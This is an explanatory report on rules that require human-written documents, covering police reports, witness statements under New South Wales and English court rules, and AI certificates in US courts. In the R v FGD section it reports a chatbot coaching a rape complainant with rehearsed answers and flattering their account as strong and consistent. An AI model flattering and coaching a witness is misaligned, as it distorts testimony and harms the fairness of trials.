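# Rules that require human-written communication, and their effect on oversight

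## What human-authorship rules are and why organizations adopt them

A human-authorship rule requires a person, rather than an AI program, to write a document or at least supply its substance. Courts, public bodies, scientific conferences, prosecutors and companies have adopted such rules since ChatGPT made fluent text available on request in late 2022. The rules cover witness statements, court filings, bids for public contracts, grant applications, research papers, peer reviews, police reports and ordinary office documents, all of which someone other than the writer has to rely on. The strictest rules forbid AI at every stage of the writing. Others allow it to correct the language, and some looser ones allow any use of AI if the writer discloses it or takes responsibility for the result.

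### One report and its readers

When a police officer in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, stops a car, searches it and arrests the driver, the officer writes a report. A supervisor reads it, then a prosecutor deciding on charges, then a judge deciding whether the arrest had a legal basis. None of them saw the arrest, and in minor cases the report is often the only account they have besides the defendant's, according to *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024). An oversight chain is a series of people who each rely on a written account from the one before to check, approve or judge something. Reports about the police themselves also pass through an oversight chain. In Seattle, "Blue Team" reports record incidents that could raise questions about an officer's conduct, and they often go up the chain of command automatically,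 KIRO 7 reported after an allegation that one employee had drafted some of them with AI.

If the arresting officer used software that drafts a narrative from body camera audio for the officer to edit and sign, the supervisor can no longer use the report to judge the officer's reasoning. Stanley argues that having to write down the reasons for a stop or a search reminds officers of the limits of their authority, and that supervisors read those reasons to find officers who do not know the limits. A well-phrased reason written by software does not show whether the officer knows them.

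If software writes an officer's report from a camera recording, the prosecutor loses the officer's memory as a separate source of evidence. Memory and recording can each contain details the other missed, such as a smell, a frightened face, or a remark the officer never heard. The prosecutor is left with the recording and a summary of it, and reading that summary may have altered what the officer remembers.

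The loss affects the judge at trial, months or years later, when officers use their reports to refresh their memories. In *AI-Generated Police Reports*, a brief for a network of elected prosecutors, Green (2025) expects defense lawyers to argue that the software wrote the report and that the officer cannot confirm its details from first-hand knowledge.

Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the software, and Green's brief is nearly as hostile to it. Both describe what a report is for, but without measuring how AI drafting affects reports. The comparison also makes the old way of writing reports look better than it is, since many departments give officers templates and some officers watch the video before they write.

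### What a reader infers from human writing

The three readers in King County lose different things, but all of them had been drawing conclusions from the bare fact that a person wrote the report. Readers of other documents do the same. There are four such inferences:

1. The writer knows what the text says.
2. The writer thought about it.
3. It cost the writer effort, and so was worth sending.
4. Someone answers for it.

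Engineers at Oxide, a computer company, argue in their policy on language models that readers keep working at a difficult passage because they assume the writer understands it. If a model generated the passage, the writer may not even have read it, and it may have no coherent meaning for the reader to find.

A manager can understand every line of a finished plan without having weighed the alternatives. Alpert (2026) wrote in *Why Clay Has an AI Writing Policy* that project specifications and status updates often serve as "proof of thought", meaning that the company wants the document partly because somebody had to think to produce it.

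Writing has normally taken longer than reading, so the effort filtered out documents that the sender didn't think were worth the time. Green similarly argues that police officers don't file frivolous reports because reports take so long to write. Readers do seem to look for effort. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) describes an experiment that collected comments from people who had been shown how much of a text AI wrote. Readers complained of missing human effort or agency in 103 responses, 77 of which came from people who had been shown a figure of 50% or more.

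*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 399 participants. Participants saw a message from a fictional acquaintance, with or without a line stating that AI had helped to write parts of it. In the first experiment, they rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate that way, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the "warm" rating by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means that the message is useless as evidence of character, and scores nearer 0 or 1 mean that it is more informative. With the label, an apology was weaker evidence of warmth, and a message of blame was weaker evidence of coldness. ChatGPT had written all the messages in that experiment, so readers were responding only to what they believed about authorship. Judging warmth is very different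 from judging probable cause, but the result fits the King County case, where the loss of a machine-written report's value as evidence is a bigger problem than any harm it does to the officer's credibility.

### What a signature can secure

A signature alone justifies only the last of the four inferences, that someone answers for the text. An officer who signs under penalty of perjury is liable for a false statement even if the officer wrote none of it. Liability also gives the signer a strong motive to read carefully, which is the best argument for requiring only a signature, but it doesn't prove that the signer did so. Daniel Clark, a senior prosecutor in King County, raised this objection in a September 2024 memo published by GeekWire. He wrote that officers would swear to AI drafts in good faith and still miss errors too small to notice. One otherwise excellent report wrongly placed an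 officer at the scene.

People readily approve finished text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions, then gave them AI versions to edit until these reflected their opinions. The writers changed the AI version only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI versions judged the writers more confident and more extreme when reading those versions, although most of the writers had said they did not want AI to make their views look more extreme.

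In fairness, the writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph had. They also faced no penalty for a careless approval, whereas a police officer would. But the experiment does show that approving a text is different from composing it, and a signature looks the same after either. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarizes research finding that writers themselves blur this distinction, since they feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors.

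It helps to distinguish accountability from attention. Accountability means that someone can question a person about a document and impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens on European government, gives the standard definition: an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament or an employer. It need not punish anyone, but punishment must be possible. Attention means that someone thought while writing the document, or actually read it.

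A person can be accountable for a message without having paid attention to it, as when an officer signs a draft unread. Someone who writes a careful anonymous letter has paid attention, but nobody can hold them to account. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) holds judges in England and Wales personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name, and separately requires them always to read the underlying documents, whatever help AI gives them.

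### Four kinds of rule

A **no-AI rule** forbids using generative AI at all to write a document. Clark's memo contains one: "All reports must be produced entirely by the authoring officer." Compliance is hard to prove because the writer has to show that they didn't use AI.

A **polishing-only rule** lets writers use AI only to correct or smooth text whose content a person wrote. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) set such a rule for its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors had to write the paper substantially themselves and could use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Checking compliance with this kind of rule requires evidence of where the ideas came from, which the wording may not reveal.

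Under a **disclosure rule**, a writer may have AI write the text but must say so. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, has such a rule for its publications and suggests a one-line acknowledgment that ChatGPT generated sections of the work. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026) wants a similar note on official content that AI generated or significantly influenced. Ferguson reports in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that California became the second U.S. state to require a notice when AI has drafted a police report. With that notice, California accepts a document that Clark's office would refuse outright. A writer can break a disclosure rule only by omitting or falsifying the declaration, a signed statement about whether or how the writer used AI.

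A **responsibility rule** holds the signer answerable for all of a text, however it was produced. For example, Alpert's policy for Clay, a software company, lets staff draft with AI but requires them to "stand behind every idea and every sentence". Under the English guidance, lawyers are similarly answerable for what they put before the court, and they generally don't need to mention AI if they have used it responsibly. An enforcer has to establish who signed the text and whether its content is sound, but not how it was drafted.

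The other three kinds all depend on provenance, meaning where a text came from, who or what wrote each part, and by what steps. The finished document seldom contains that information. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It writes by calculating how likely each possible continuation is, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating, and the output is normally plain text with no label of origin. A detector is software that estimates from a text alone whether AI wrote it, but even an accurate detector cannot establish whose idea a sentence expresses. Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS used, cuts a paper into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words, calculates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper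 can score 100% even if a person wrote some of the words.

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, show how far definitions of AI text diverge. They describe a text's history by labeling each token (a word or piece of a word) as human, AI or mixed, and attaching to each AI or mixed token the prompt behind it. A simple test counts a passage as AI text if its share of AI tokens reaches a threshold, τ. Setting τ just above zero comes close to a no-AI rule, though a strict one would also count mixed tokens. No value of τ yields a rule that allows AI only for polishing, because rewording can replace most of the words without adding an idea, while a single inserted sentence can supply the main argument. To tell these cases apart, an enforcer would need the prompts or earlier drafts. Dycke and colleagues conclude that the same text, with the same history, can be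 acceptable under one definition and unacceptable under another.

People confuse these kinds of rules, most often by treating disclosure as permission. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) tested Australian university policies against a fixed set of cases, giving 300 policy-case pairings. The disclosure requirement was met in 117 pairings, but only 27 of the 300 were judged permitted, all with conditions. At least 90 pairings that met the disclosure requirement were therefore judged prohibited, a possible breach or unclear.

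Disclosure rules are also by far the most common kind in academic publishing. Of the 5,114 journals in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025), 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, and most of the rest had no identifiable policy. Readers often learn little from these disclosures. According to *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026), a statement that AI helped to prepare a manuscript covers both a grammar check and the framing of the whole argument.

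Disclosing AI use is also not the same as taking responsibility for the content. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found that computer scientists consistently expect the two together. But among 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences, 98% of those at EMNLP 2025 and 77% of those at ICLR 2026 contained no declaration of responsibility. The engineers at Oxide warn that volunteering the use of AI can even be a way of distancing oneself from the content. Bovens argued long before this that openness gives a forum information, but that there is no accountability unless the forum asks questions.

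### Reasons about authorship and reasons that accompany it

Organizations usually give several reasons for a human-authorship rule, and some have little to do with who wrote the text. One way to sort them is to ask which would still apply if the model made no factual errors, ran on the organization's own computers, and served people who could submit only a fixed number of documents. The reasons that would no longer apply are about accuracy, confidentiality or volume rather than authorship.

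Concerns about invented citations and confidentiality do not justify requiring human authorship. Invented citations have embarrassed many lawyers, and the English guidance warns judges about them, but a reader can look up a case without knowing who typed its name, and a person can cite a false one without AI. The problem also shrinks as models improve. Confidentiality rules restrict what people share with an AI, whoever writes the final text. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that of 18 medical journals that partly allow reviewers to use AI, 15 forbid them to upload the manuscript. A reviewer who pasted a manuscript into a public chatbot for a summary, and then wrote every word of the review alone, would break that rule.

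The Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code*, guidance for volunteers who contribute to the programming language, names the main risks of AI as "overwhelming volume and lack of understanding". A cap on submissions deals with the volume, but it doesn't help a reviewer who asks a contributor to explain a change and finds that the contributor cannot.

The NeurIPS chairs' reasons mostly pass the test. They accepted that an author might check every line of AI output and use the software only to rephrase human ideas. But they objected that a reader cannot know this, so reviewers have to do the checking instead of the author. They also asked who deserves the credit.

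King County's rule is the stricter of the two, but much of the argument for it would no longer apply if the software improved. Clark mainly objected to confidentiality problems, errors, and software that keeps no draft, which would leave an officer unable to prove later that the software had made a mistake. Clark hoped that such reports would become reliable in the near future. A spokesperson told FOX 13 Seattle that the office was not against technology and wanted cases to hold up in court. Better software would not resolve Stanley's objection that even a flawless summary of the recording would leave the prosecutor without the officer's independent memory.

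Oxide bars its staff from using AI for any public writing or for anything a colleague expects to come from a person, such as chat and e-mail. Staff may use AI to generate technical documentation and detailed responses to customers' requests for proposals, provided that they verify the text and remain accountable for it, because readers want these documents to be correct and seldom ask who wrote them.

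## Sworn evidence in New South Wales and England

A witness statement should report what one particular person saw, heard or did, so a judge reading it needs to know whose words it contains. In February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales, the Australian state's highest court, barred AI from writing such statements. An official advisory body in England and Wales recommended a similar but looser rule in October 2026. Both rest on the principle that testimony should be in the witness's own words, though lawyers have long strained that principle by drafting the statements themselves.

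### The New South Wales ban

The Australian rule is Practice Note SC Gen 23, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), from the Supreme Court of New South Wales. Chief Justice Andrew Bell issued a first version in November 2024 and replaced it in January 2025, before that version took effect. The replacement has applied to all proceedings since 3 February 2025.

The New South Wales rule covers affidavits (written statements that the maker swears or affirms to be true), witness statements and character references. Nobody may use generative AI to produce their content or for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing" a witness's evidence. Each document must also include a statement that AI was not used in these ways.

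Software that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes, translates or formats falls outside the note's definition of generative AI, so a witness can use a spelling checker. But smoothing a clumsy sentence counts as rephrasing, which makes this rule stricter than one that allows AI only for polishing and slightly looser than one that bans AI entirely. The definition depends on what the software does, not which product it is. A witness who asks ChatGPT to fix only the spelling is therefore arguably within the exclusion, but not if the program rewords something and the witness doesn't notice.

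The ban also exempts work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting, and the note expressly allows AI to produce chronologies and to summarize documents and transcripts. A solicitor can therefore have AI put two thousand e-mails in order, interview the witness with the resulting chronology on the table, and then write the affidavit without AI, all within the rules. It is harder to tell whether the witness remembers a meeting or has just read about it in the chronology. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* warns that AI-generated chronologies can change how a witness remembers or presents an account, though a chronology by a junior lawyer could do the same.

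Expert witnesses, who give opinions instead of recollections, need the court's permission before using AI to draft any part of their reports. The application must name the program and version, the proposed use, the benefit, and the documents the expert wants to give the program. An expert who gets permission must say which parts of the report drew on AI and normally has to attach a record of how it was used, including the prompts. This is a type of process record, meaning saved drafts or logs that show how a text was produced. The note's examples are software that analyzes sound or video, searches very large data sets or runs statistics, so the court seems to have had tools for analysis in mind more than tools for writing.

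The rules are much less strict for written submissions, in which lawyers argue the case. Lawyers may draft them with AI, but the author must state in the document that they have verified that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant, and may not leave the checking to another AI program. Many American courts have concentrated on this kind of document.

The court lets AI write a barrister's argument but forbids it to write or alter a witness's words. The reason given in the note is that affidavits should reflect "a person's own knowledge, not AI-generated content". A judge can assess an argument without knowing who wrote it, but testimony has value only because of its source. The note opens with a list of AI's risks, including invented citations, biased or outdated data, leaks of confidential material and breach of copyright, but these apply to submissions as much as to affidavits,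 so they can't explain why the court treats the two differently.

The note sets no penalty of its own for breaking the ban. But in an affidavit, the required statement is part of what the witness swears, so a witness who lies about using AI is lying on oath.

### One sentence, improved

Suppose a witness to a road accident writes, "I think the van was going quite fast. It came round the corner and then I heard a bang." The witness asks a chatbot to make the statement clearer and more professional. The chatbot draws on the rest of the draft and returns, "The van came round the corner at speed and struck the cyclist."

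The new sentence reads better, but it changes the evidence. Removing "I think" turns an impression into a fact, and the witness, who heard a bang, now appears to have seen the collision. The sentence may still be true, since the van probably did hit the cyclist. But a judge deciding how the accident happened would mistake it for an eyewitness account of the impact.

A gentler edit might keep both the doubt and the bang: "I believe the van was travelling quite fast. It came round the corner, and I then heard a bang." New South Wales forbids this version too, because rephrasing is enough to break the rule. This strictness avoids arguments over which changes matter, though it looks fussy. It also avoids relying on witnesses to catch harmful changes, which the experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests would be unwise. Witnesses have more reason to be careful than the experiment's participants,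 but they may also feel that the confident version is what they meant.

The rules disadvantage people who write badly. A witness with little schooling might need a light edit to produce a statement the judge can follow.

### The proposal for England and Wales

Under English civil procedure, a witness statement should already be in the witness's own words "if practicable". Practice Direction 57AC goes further in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial and property disputes. It discourages lawyers from asking leading questions when they take a statement for trial, and it requires a lawyer who helps prepare one to sign a certificate of compliance. Neither rule was written with AI in mind.

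The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, agreed in January 2025 to set up a working group on the subject, according to the Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The group published its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, on 17 February 2026.

The group proposed different rules for different documents. Pleadings, which set out each side's case, and skeleton arguments, which summarize the legal points, would need only the name of the lawyer taking professional responsibility. This is a responsibility rule, and the group thought existing duties were strong enough to support it. Lawyers may not mislead the court, and the sanctions for doing so range from a public admonition or a costs order to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. One regulated firm, Garfield Law, already uses an AI platform to produce simple court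 documents, with named solicitors accountable for them.

The group also objected to declarations on these documents on practical grounds. AI was becoming so embedded in legal software that it might soon be hard to tell when a lawyer had used it, and a declaration would lead to more questions and delay.

For witness statements at trial, the group nevertheless proposed a declaration that AI had not generated the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". The wording is almost the same as that of New South Wales, which the group had cited. Transcription would be exempt. The practical objection applies equally here, since a witness's word processor is no easier to inspect than a lawyer's, but the group evidently thought the declaration was worth requiring for testimony.

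It gave less protection to statements made for hearings before trial, which would need only a responsible lawyer's name. The group saw little relevant difference between these statements and pleadings, and lawyers make some of these statements in their own names. But witnesses are seldom cross-examined (questioned by the opposing side) at that stage, so a judge has less chance of noticing that software has changed a witness's account.

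### What respondents said, and what the Council recommended

The consultation closed on 14 April 2026, and the Council published an update on 30 June. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) quotes the update as finding "a high degree of alignment" on pleadings and skeleton arguments. But respondents disagreed about witness statements, and some feared that AI would reshape or embellish evidence in ways that might not be apparent. The working group accepted that many of these worries predated AI, and considered whether statements of truth, disclosure of documents and cross-examination already dealt with them.

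According to Legal Futures, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers agreed that trial statements should be in the witness's own words and wanted AI confined to basic functions such as spelling and grammar. But it was concerned about a compulsory declaration because the documents a witness relies on when writing may themselves be AI-generated. For example, a claimant who checks dates against a letter from a clinic may not know that software wrote the letter.

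The final report, published at the end of October 2026, kept the declaration but changed it. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), witnesses of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. The group stressed that it was concerned with the result, not the tool. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) explains that the declaration would not rule out any particular program and that lawyers who sign statements in their professional role would be exempt.

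The word "substantive" makes the February wording less strict. The gentler edit of the van sentence would probably pass in England, though the group also said it wanted evidence in the witness's own words, and the edited sentence is not quite that. The word "influenced" makes the rule stricter. *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, published by Law360, quotes lawyers who said that even routine preparation and research might count. New South Wales, by contrast, has an exemption for preparatory work. An English witness whose solicitor brought an AI chronology to the interview would have to decide whether it had influenced the statement, and might not know that AI had made it.

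The Civil Justice Council would require experts to declare when AI had generated or influenced the substance of their reports, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. Unlike New South Wales, it would not require them to ask permission before using AI. In a 2025 survey cited in the Council's interim report, 20% of respondents had used AI in their work as expert witnesses. The Council also rejected a general declaration for lawyers' own documents and a general duty to name the tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. In the interim report, it had raised the concern that naming tools might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

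The Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules of the civil courts, would have to turn these recommendations into a new practice direction. They seem likely to be adopted, since Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, is the incoming Master of the Rolls, the senior judge in charge of civil justice. Judges may also act before then. On 9 November, So (2026) reported in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* that a judge had given experts an instruction in line with the Council's recommendation.

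The group's remit did not cover people without lawyers, and the group asked the Council and the Rule Committee to urgently consider guidance for them. This is a large gap, because a chatbot may be the only source of help some of them have.

### A lawyer's draft and a chatbot's draft

A statement "in the witness's own words" has never had to be typed by the witness. Solicitors usually prepare the statements, as the Civil Justice Council acknowledges, and even the strict Practice Direction 57AC lets a lawyer take "primary responsibility for drafting" if the statement does not go beyond the notes or other record of what the witness said. A careless or partisan solicitor could turn "I think the van was going quite fast" into "at speed" as easily as ChatGPT could. SC Gen 23 would not apply to that solicitor, because it governs only AI, but other professional duties would.

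The usual reason for treating solicitors and chatbots differently is that a solicitor can be punished for distorting evidence and a chatbot can't. That is a good reason to worry about a witness using ChatGPT without a solicitor, but a much weaker reason to stop a solicitor from drafting with AI, since the solicitor would have the same duties and could sign the same certificate.

A better answer is that the solicitor has met the witness and, when taking the statement, can ask, "Did you see it hit him?" and write down the answer. A chatbot asked to tidy a paragraph will usually tidy it, and may fill any gap with whatever probably happened. Its replies may also favour the witness. In a criminal case discussed below, a chatbot told a complainant that it would assemble their account so they could see "how strong and consistent your account actually is". A solicitor might think the same, but would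 know not to build the evidence around that opinion. Software could be set up to ask neutral questions and leave gaps alone, so this objection applies to chatbots as witnesses now use them.

Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements*, a commentary from a set of London barristers, gives arguments on both sides. One argument against AI use is that if AI statements are especially persuasive, witnesses who write honestly in their own words will be at a disadvantage. In its favour, word processors already suggest phrases, lawyers already help clients to find them, and AI could help people with learning difficulties or little education to be understood. Neither set of rules has resolved whether it is fair that a witness with a solicitor gets professional help with wording, while a witness without one in New South Wales may not use AI, the nearest free substitute.

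An AI draft is worse than a solicitor's when a witness produces it alone, keeps no earlier version and signs whatever comes back. If a solicitor records the interview, has AI draft strictly from the transcript, checks the draft against it and keeps both, the result seems no worse than the solicitor's own prose and may be closer to what the witness said. The Council's working group warned in its interim report that AI-prepared statements could mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or audio of the interview, but the same is true of statements that lawyers prepare without AI.

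### What cross-examination can expose

Three English cases from 2026 suggest that questioning a witness works well when there is an earlier account to compare with the later one, and badly otherwise.

*Godwin v Godwin* concerned what should happen to a dead person's body, and neither side had a lawyer. The defendant and his former wife disclosed in their statements that they had limited help with grammar, spelling and presentation from a "digital assistant", which was ChatGPT. They said that each had written a first draft and that the program had not added, removed or rearranged a word. Judge Klein never saw the first drafts. In passages that Doughty Street Chambers reproduces, the judge pointed out that their word processors could have checked the spelling, and that people do not normally call an AI tool a "digital assistant" when they speak. ChatGPT may have contributed the phrase. The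 judge could not be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words, and so treated their evidence cautiously.

Nobody proved that ChatGPT had changed anything. If the two witnesses were telling the truth, they lost credibility partly because they mentioned using ChatGPT for the kind of correction that even New South Wales allows. The judge did not exclude their evidence, but a witness who reads the case might reasonably conclude that it is safer not to disclose such use.

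In a family case, *M v F*, a witness who had used AI on a statement was reportedly questioned at length and in detail about how, and the judge still did not fully understand the process afterwards. In *AI in the family courts*, julia507 gives this account second-hand, relying on another lawyer's commentary. It fits *Godwin*, though, in that questions about software reveal little if the witness can't reconstruct what it did.

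The third case came out differently. A complainant in a rape trial had asked AI for help in preparing for court, and their phone contained a summary of their account and 24 likely questions from the defense, with suggested answers. The trial judge ruled that this was witness coaching, which English law forbids, and stopped the case because a fair trial had become impossible. In June, three Court of Appeal judges reversed that decision in *R v FGD* (2026). The complainant had apparently given a recorded police interview years before using AI, so the main account was unaffected and a jury could compare the later answers with the suggested ones. The judges added that ordinary coaching is dangerous partly because it happens in private with no full record, but in this case all of the AI's coaching was on the phone.

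On that last point, AI compares well with lawyers. A chat log can show every suggestion, while a meeting between a solicitor and a witness may leave only the solicitor's notes. But the log helps only if somebody keeps it and the other side gets to see it. In *FGD*, the log came to light by accident, after a dispute over screenshots led the trial judge to order a download of the entire phone. The appeal judges were uneasy about how intrusive that order was. They also said all witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare their evidence.

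Questioning can expose the van sentence's claim that the witness saw the collision. Asked "Did you see the van hit the cyclist?", an honest witness will say "no", which discredits the improved statement, whoever improved it. The claim about speed is harder to correct, because a witness who has read "at speed" several times before trial may come to believe it, and will then repeat it sincerely under any amount of pressure. The Court of Appeal quoted an older judgment, *Momodou*, which warned that even an honest witness may unknowingly shift the emphasis of an account to fit what seems a better memory. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), an article for lawyers in Queensland, Australia, cites research by Samantha Chan and colleagues in which chatbots amplified false memories in witness interviews.

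In that situation, only the first draft, which contains the words "I think", could expose the change. Proctor therefore advises lawyers who tidy a witness's account with a chatbot to keep that draft. SC Gen 23 requires a record of prompts from experts who get leave to use AI, but only a statement from ordinary witnesses that they didn't use it.

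## Lawyers' filings in American courts

Most American court rules on AI cover briefs, motions and complaints, the documents in which parties set out their claims and arguments. The case for requiring human authorship is weaker for these documents than for testimony, but a few judges forbid AI drafting. Many others allow it but require a declaration, usually called a certificate, that the filer used AI or that a person checked the result. Other courts hold the signer responsible for the document and do not ask about AI use.

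*Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray, gives a rough idea of the proportions. In mid-October 2026, it had 5 entries labeled as prohibiting AI, 190 as requiring disclosure or verification, and 479 as suggesting caution. These figures are not counts of courts, because the tracker mixes standing orders, which apply to every case before a judge, with decisions in single cases, and one entry can have several labels. Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in Manhattan, accounts for at least three of the 190, with one rule and two decisions applying it. The tracker has no label for courts that rely on the signature alone, and many of those courts have issued no order to track.

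### From one proposed rule to many certificates

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York penalized two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. The episode prompted several judges to issue orders on AI, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. Later that year, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring a certificate with every filing.

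Under the proposed Rule 32.3, a filer would tick one of two boxes to certify either that nobody had used generative AI to draft the document, or that a person had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy, "including all citations and legal analysis", and approved it. If the certificate was false, the court could strike the document and punish the signer. *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, welcomed the idea and predicted closer scrutiny for any brief with the AI box ticked.

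Some other lawyers told the court that the rule was unnecessary, and others said that it did not go far enough, Law360 reported. The court dropped the rule in June 2024 with little explanation, but reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings and warned that "I used AI" would be no excuse. It has since punished invented citations without requiring a certificate. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided in February 2026, it fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

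Trial judges continued to write their own rules. Judges in the Western District of North Carolina came close to banning AI in briefs by requiring a certificate with each one that AI had not helped prepare it.

Judge Broderick's Rule 4(J), in force since 29 October 2025, is more typical. Anyone who uses generative AI in the "preparation" of a filing must disclose it. Anyone who uses it in "drafting" must also certify that they have independently reviewed the AI-generated portions and complied with Rule 11, the federal rule on what lawyers certify by signing a filing. Using AI for research requires no certificate. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to outline a brief and then writes it unaided would therefore seem to have to disclose the AI use but not file a certificate, although the rule could be clearer. Ropes & Gray reports that in December 2025 Broderick told the parties in one case to identify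 any documents they had prepared with AI, and warned that he would strike those that still lacked a certificate.

A filing can disclose AI use and still be unreliable. In *Perez v. Evans*, which Broderick decided a month before his rule took effect, a man without a lawyer noted seventeen times that he was using ChatGPT, but still cited cases and quotations that did not exist. Broderick called such citations "a tremendous waste" of time. He imposed no sanction, partly because the man had been open about using ChatGPT.

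Under an order that the Texas magistrate judge Bill Davis signed on 16 April 2026, published by FindLaw, the court takes a missing certificate to mean that nobody used AI on the filing. A lawyer who checks every line of an AI draft but forgets the certificate therefore misleads the court. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his AI order after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

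### The constitutional challenge in Colorado

Nina Wang, a federal trial judge in Colorado, requires a certificate signed by everyone who helped draft a filing, whether or not they used AI. If AI drafted any of the language, including language that someone later edited, each signer must certify that a person reviewed that language for accuracy and that every citation is real.

The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* asked Wang to declare her standing order inapplicable and unconstitutional. He argued that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, that it violated his rights to due process and equal protection, that it "encroaches upon" work product (the preparatory material that a party may keep from the other side), and that it amounted to legislating from the bench. Wang refused on 17 April 2026. Her only response to these arguments was that they were "without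 merit."

The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) supplies the free speech reasoning that the order lacks. Courts already require many statements in briefs, including word counts and disclosures of who paid for an outside group's brief. They also restrict what lawyers may say, such as by excluding inadmissible evidence. Judges do not generally treat such rules as raising First Amendment questions. A rule might be different if it forced lawyers to express a viewpoint, which a certificate about software does not do.

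The work-product objection deserved a fuller answer. Wang's certificate reveals only whether the filer used AI, which seems a small intrusion. An order to hand over the prompts would be much harder to defend, because prompts can show what a lawyer thinks of the case. *Hessert* gives no guidance on how much a judge may require lawyers to disclose, and as one trial judge's decision, it doesn't bind other judges.

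### Statewide rules in New York and Florida

In July 2025, New York state judge Nancy Bannon wrote that using AI in connection with filings was a "sanctionable infraction". She could not confirm that the plaintiff had used it, and took the matter no further. Less than a year later, the state's courts adopted nearly the opposite position.

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161 of the court rules, which took effect on 1 June 2026. Part 161 sets a policy for civil and criminal cases that courts should neither prohibit the use of AI to prepare papers nor require anyone to disclose it. The stated reason is that people who submit papers have the same duties whether or not they used AI. The definition of "papers" includes affidavits, which New South Wales forbids people to write with AI, but excludes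 material offered as evidence.

Individual judges may still adopt a rule on AI, and Part 161 encourages them to use a model text. The model requires anyone who uses AI to review the paper and make sure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The signature certifies that the review took place and that nothing in the paper is fabricated. A lawyer who skipped the review would therefore break the rule even if every citation were real, though it is hard to see how a judge would find out.

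Part 161 does not apply in federal courts. A Manhattan lawyer who uses the same chatbot to draft two briefs may have to disclose that to Judge Broderick in federal court but not to a state judge.

Florida also changed its rules in 2026 to make filers verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A statewide duty like this gives local judges less reason to add their own disclosure requirements.

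### What leads to a sanction

Judges usually act because a citation is false, and seldom penalize AI prose alone, even when they recognize it. In *Celli v. New York City*, Judge John Cronan found in June 2025 that most of one litigant's motions were "transparently authored" by AI. He imposed no sanction but warned that if more frivolous motions followed, he would bar the litigant from using AI and require a sworn statement that none had been used.

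Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains the main database of these cases. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out AI use that caused no such problem. By 23 November 2026, it had 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

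Not every entry in the database records a punishment. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026, of which 587 involved lawyers. Only 158 of those 587 included a payment of more than a dollar, whether in fines or the other side's fees, and the median payment was $3,000. Courts also commonly issue warnings or order lawyers to explain the error.

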